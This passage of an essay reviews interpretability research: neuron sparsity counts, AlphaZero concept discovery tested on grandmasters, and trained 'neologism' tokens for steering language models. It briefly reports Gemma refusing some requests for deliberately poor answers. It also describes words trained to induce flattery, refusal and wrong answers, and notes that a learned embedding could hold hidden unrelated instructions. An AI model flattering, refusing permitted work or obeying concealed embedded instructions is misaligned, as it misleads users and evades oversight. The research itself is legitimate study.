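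Another objection is that a neuron with one clear job in ordinary text might have a different job in other kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want explanations most when a model does something unexpected, and asks for tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

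### Too many neurons at once

Even neurons with clear meanings would make a poor explanation if explaining each output took hundreds of thousands of them. Tigges and colleagues argue that most activations hardly matter. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

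inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this holds for other models. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token still grew about twentyfold. The number also grew in the three other families of ordinary models, those without experts:

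| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

According to inneratom-ai, the share of neurons needed in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied also depends on which neurons are counted. That model has an extra block of neurons that processes every token, and the original test left this block alone. If the block is included, the test kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

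A 2.9% rise may also matter more than it seems to. Bushnaq objected that small increases in loss from SAEs can represent a large amount of lost training, and the same could be true of removing neurons.

These findings are compatible with the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because inneratom-ai counted neurons without examining what they do. A study of their meanings was still to come in late November 2026. The count is also compatible with Arora and colleagues' circuits of 200 neurons, because those circuits explain a single choice, such as "is" or "are", while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve everything the model predicts about the next token.

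For broader questions, somebody has to group the neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to cluster them. Clusters lack the advantages that neurons have by construction. The network determines which 257 neurons it has for the question about Dallas, but a different analyst could have picked neurons other than the 23, or sorted them into four groups instead of six.

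## Concepts for which people have no word

Arora and colleagues sorted neurons into groups such as "Texas", choosing neurons that already had meaningful descriptions. But a model may also rely on concepts that nobody has described. There are three possibilities for any concept a model uses. It may already have a name, like "king safety" in chess. It may have no name, but people can learn to recognise it from examples, as they can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to describe it. Or people may be unable to learn it at all.

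Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because players have a rich vocabulary and computers have been stronger than any human for decades. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the program's activations. Players therefore already have names for part of what AlphaZero represents.

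Human concepts seem to fit less well deeper inside a network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in later ones. Whatever replaces these concepts need not be profound, since the network may partly rely on patterns tied to familiar positions. The paper notes that it plays far worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

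### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They used AlphaZero's own preferences instead of labelled examples like those Kim and colleagues collected for stripes, because nobody knew what to label.

Before it moves, AlphaZero plays out many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues compared the preferred continuation with a worse one from the same position. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the activations in one layer after $t$ moves of each. A concept is a vector $v$ that solves

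$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The condition requires the concept to be more strongly present at every step of the good plan than in the bad one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so the optimization must require some minimum difference. Minimizing $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, sets most of them to zero. If one activation is higher throughout the good plan and another goes up and down, the solution will tend to use only the first. Schut and colleagues also added worse continuations that branch off later, which narrows the set of possible vectors.

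Each of the two layers they searched has 16,384 activations, and one plan supplies far fewer conditions than that. A vector that meets the conditions will therefore nearly always exist, whether or not it stands for anything, so screening out meaningless vectors depends mostly on the next two filters.

The filter for teachability used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, which chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of a concept's example positions. The student trained on some of the examples and was tested on others, while a comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Students that trained on a concept's examples beat the comparison students on that concept, but they also beat them on random positions, so the examples seem to have taught more than that one concept.

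The filter for novelty asked whether a vector is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both kinds of games through the network and extracted the main directions of the activations, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for those of grandmasters. The novelty score is the difference between two reconstruction errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2 .$$

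They kept a concept only if the score was positive for every number of directions $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 both. The score measures what people play rather than what they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but consider unsound could count as new.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster looked for the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

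| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes a pawn move, and retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, so the detour only looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle had played the bishop directly to its final square. That player solved none of four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards.

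Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, got worse on 2 and stayed the same on 3. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight gains and two losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

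The bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The AI students had one, but no grandmaster studied an equal number of unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept and list other possible influences, such as differences in puzzle difficulty.

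It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues summarise one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and admit that these concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. For the concept with the bishop detour, they say it is not immediately clear what the examples have in common. The study is fairly good evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero's plans without having words for it, but much weaker evidence that each vector is a single idea.

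### The argument for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should invent words for concepts that have none.

1. **People and machines divide up the world differently.** In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think the general idea behind the move is still not understood.
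2. **Understanding and controlling a model requires communication about its concepts.** People have to be able to refer to a concept before they can ask about it or ask for it.
3. **Communication needs short expressions at a useful level of detail.** A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little.
4. **Existing words are poor labels for machine concepts.** If no word comes close, people need a long description, as they do for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a kind of sociable cosiness. If a word does come close, it tempts people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs.

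Their example for the last point is a unit that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and named the "sentiment neuron". It tracked the sentiment of reviews quite well but probably differed systematically from human ideas of sentiment. A new label would have reminded people to look for the differences.

The first premise most needs evidence, and the paper openly assumes it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reject the objection that machine concepts will come closer to ours as models improve. They argue that models that surpass people will widen the gap, because we do not yet know how to do what those models do. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine could be stronger by combining familiar concepts faster or more accurately. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's new concepts often combined known ones in ways that break with human principles.

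### Training a new word

There is a way to add a word to a language model without changing the rest of it. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. To teach a neologism (a new word), researchers add one token $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$ and collect examples. Each example has a request $x$ that contains the word, such as "Give me a $w$ answer", a response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a response $y_r$ that doesn't. Training then solves

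$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low if the model prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. Only $E_w$ changes. In the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B, that means 4,096 numbers. Without the new word in the prompt, the model behaves exactly as before.

In one early test, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to capture one of a model's own concepts in a new word. They had Google's Gemma score its own answers, then trained the word on the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in the new word's sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good answers, Gemma sometimes refused, and the average score was 3.2.

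Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly. They trained words for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B, using 2,100 examples for each, and then asked the model what the words meant. To check its answers, they put them into the prompt in place of the new word and compared the effects. The table shows how far each prompt moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%):

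| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The words worked well except for long answers. Some of Gemma's descriptions of the words were apt too. It said the word for wrong answers stood for incomplete or incoherent replies, "like a digital shrug", although its training had never included a description.

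Other answers were what Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, words whose connection to the concept makes sense only to machines. In an informal experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the word that produces one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply shrank from 37 sentences to 4.

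However, Gemma's synonyms may describe what was left of the embeddings' old meanings. Each embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word, "accurate" for the concepts about length and "single" for the other four. Gemma's synonyms for short answers were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and its synonyms for frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Both lists fit the starting words much better than the concepts.

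The long descriptions have a different weakness. Gemini wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The questions could trigger the trained behaviour, so Gemini could have based a description on, for example, the shortness of the answers rather than on what they stated. The researchers suspect that something similar happened with the concept "like".

By 2026, other researchers had adopted the method mainly to control models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trains words that stand for skills and can be combined, while Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, add exercises in which the model has to recognise or name the behaviour. But a word that controls a model need not stand for one concept. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies learned embeddings that store an entire arbitrary text, so an embedding could also hold several unrelated instructions.

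### Would a longer description do?

One objection to new words is that people can describe anything with the words they have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, but reply that the description may be too long to use and that short words can be combined (without "house" there would be no "houseboat"). This is a good reason to name a concept that comes up often. It does not support the title of their paper, because people can understand a concept even if its description is cumbersome.

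In the experiments so far, ordinary English has done about as well as new words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on Mistral 7B with two concepts. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. But these comparisons favour English, because the researchers had used the same instructions to produce the training examples. Six of the seven concepts in the table above are as easy to name as these two, and the seventh, frequent use of "like", takes only a few words to describe.

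One concept from Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues is a harder case for both sides. They trained a new word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the word and 28% when given five examples instead. Although the concept can be defined in one sentence, a person who knows both the definition and the word still could not look at two answers and reliably pick the more probable one.

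In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested how well existing words can explain chess moves. Their method, BinProp, has a language model write short programs that check a position for some property, such as a lead in material. It keeps properties that are more common in winning positions and uses them to explain why the chess engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. A good explanation should hold in new positions that follow the better move and fail in those that follow the worse one. It should also fail in "nearby negatives", where a player makes the better move but later loses the advantage. These positions help catch explanations based on accidental differences, such as "Black has a pawn on d6". An explanation's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups of positions.

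The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 29.6% with BinProp and 3.1% when simply asked for an explanation. Both scores are below the average of about 35% that tossing a coin for every position would give. That comparison is a little unfair, because a real property often gives the same answer for all positions from one game, which scores zero. Choosing the best property from all eight models with hindsight raised the average to 66%. Choosing this way inflates the result, but it suggests that the difficulty is partly in choosing the right description and not only in a lack of words. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of comparisons, but the difference from 50% is within the margin of error. Press and Golubev don't claim that the engine uses these properties.

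The objection is right that new words are not always necessary, and a new word would not help a reader who cannot yet recognise what it refers to. The grandmasters improved without names or descriptions for the concepts. A name becomes useful later, when people want to discuss a concept or build on it, because like a cognitive chunk it saves them from going through the contents every time.

### What would count as understanding

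*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes three levels of machine learning that the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed. A weak learner only improves its predictions, a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong one teaches it to people, who can then use it. For the ultra-strong level, *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) also requires that people who receive the explanation do better on new cases than people who learn by themselves. In that paper's experiment, which trained people on electrical circuits and tested them on related problems, explanations written by language models did not yet meet this standard.

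Schut and colleagues' study tested players on new cases but lacked the comparison. It also used only puzzles in which the concept applied. Someone who understands a concept should be able to tell where it doesn't apply, and positions like Press and Golubev's nearby negatives could test this. A better experiment would give half the players examples of a concept and the other half equally good AlphaZero positions without it, then test both groups on a mixture of positions with and without the concept.

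Success in such a test would show that people had learned a useful concept, but not that the model relies on it. To show that it does, people should also be able to predict how the model's choice changes when the concept is strengthened or removed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related point about systems that describe a model's internal state in a sentence and then check whether the state can be rebuilt from that sentence. A successful check shows which state the sentence refers to, but not what the state does.

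It is much harder to show that people cannot learn a concept at all. The grandmasters might have needed more examples, more time or a better teacher to learn the two concepts on which they got worse. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that could talk with players, work out what each already understands, and choose puzzles just beyond that. If people create new features when a task requires them, as Schyns and his colleagues argue, such teaching may be enough for them to learn some concepts that now seem out of reach. The best candidates for concepts that people cannot learn are probably those that depend on thousands of tiny influences at once, such as the exact probability Gemini assigns to a sentence.
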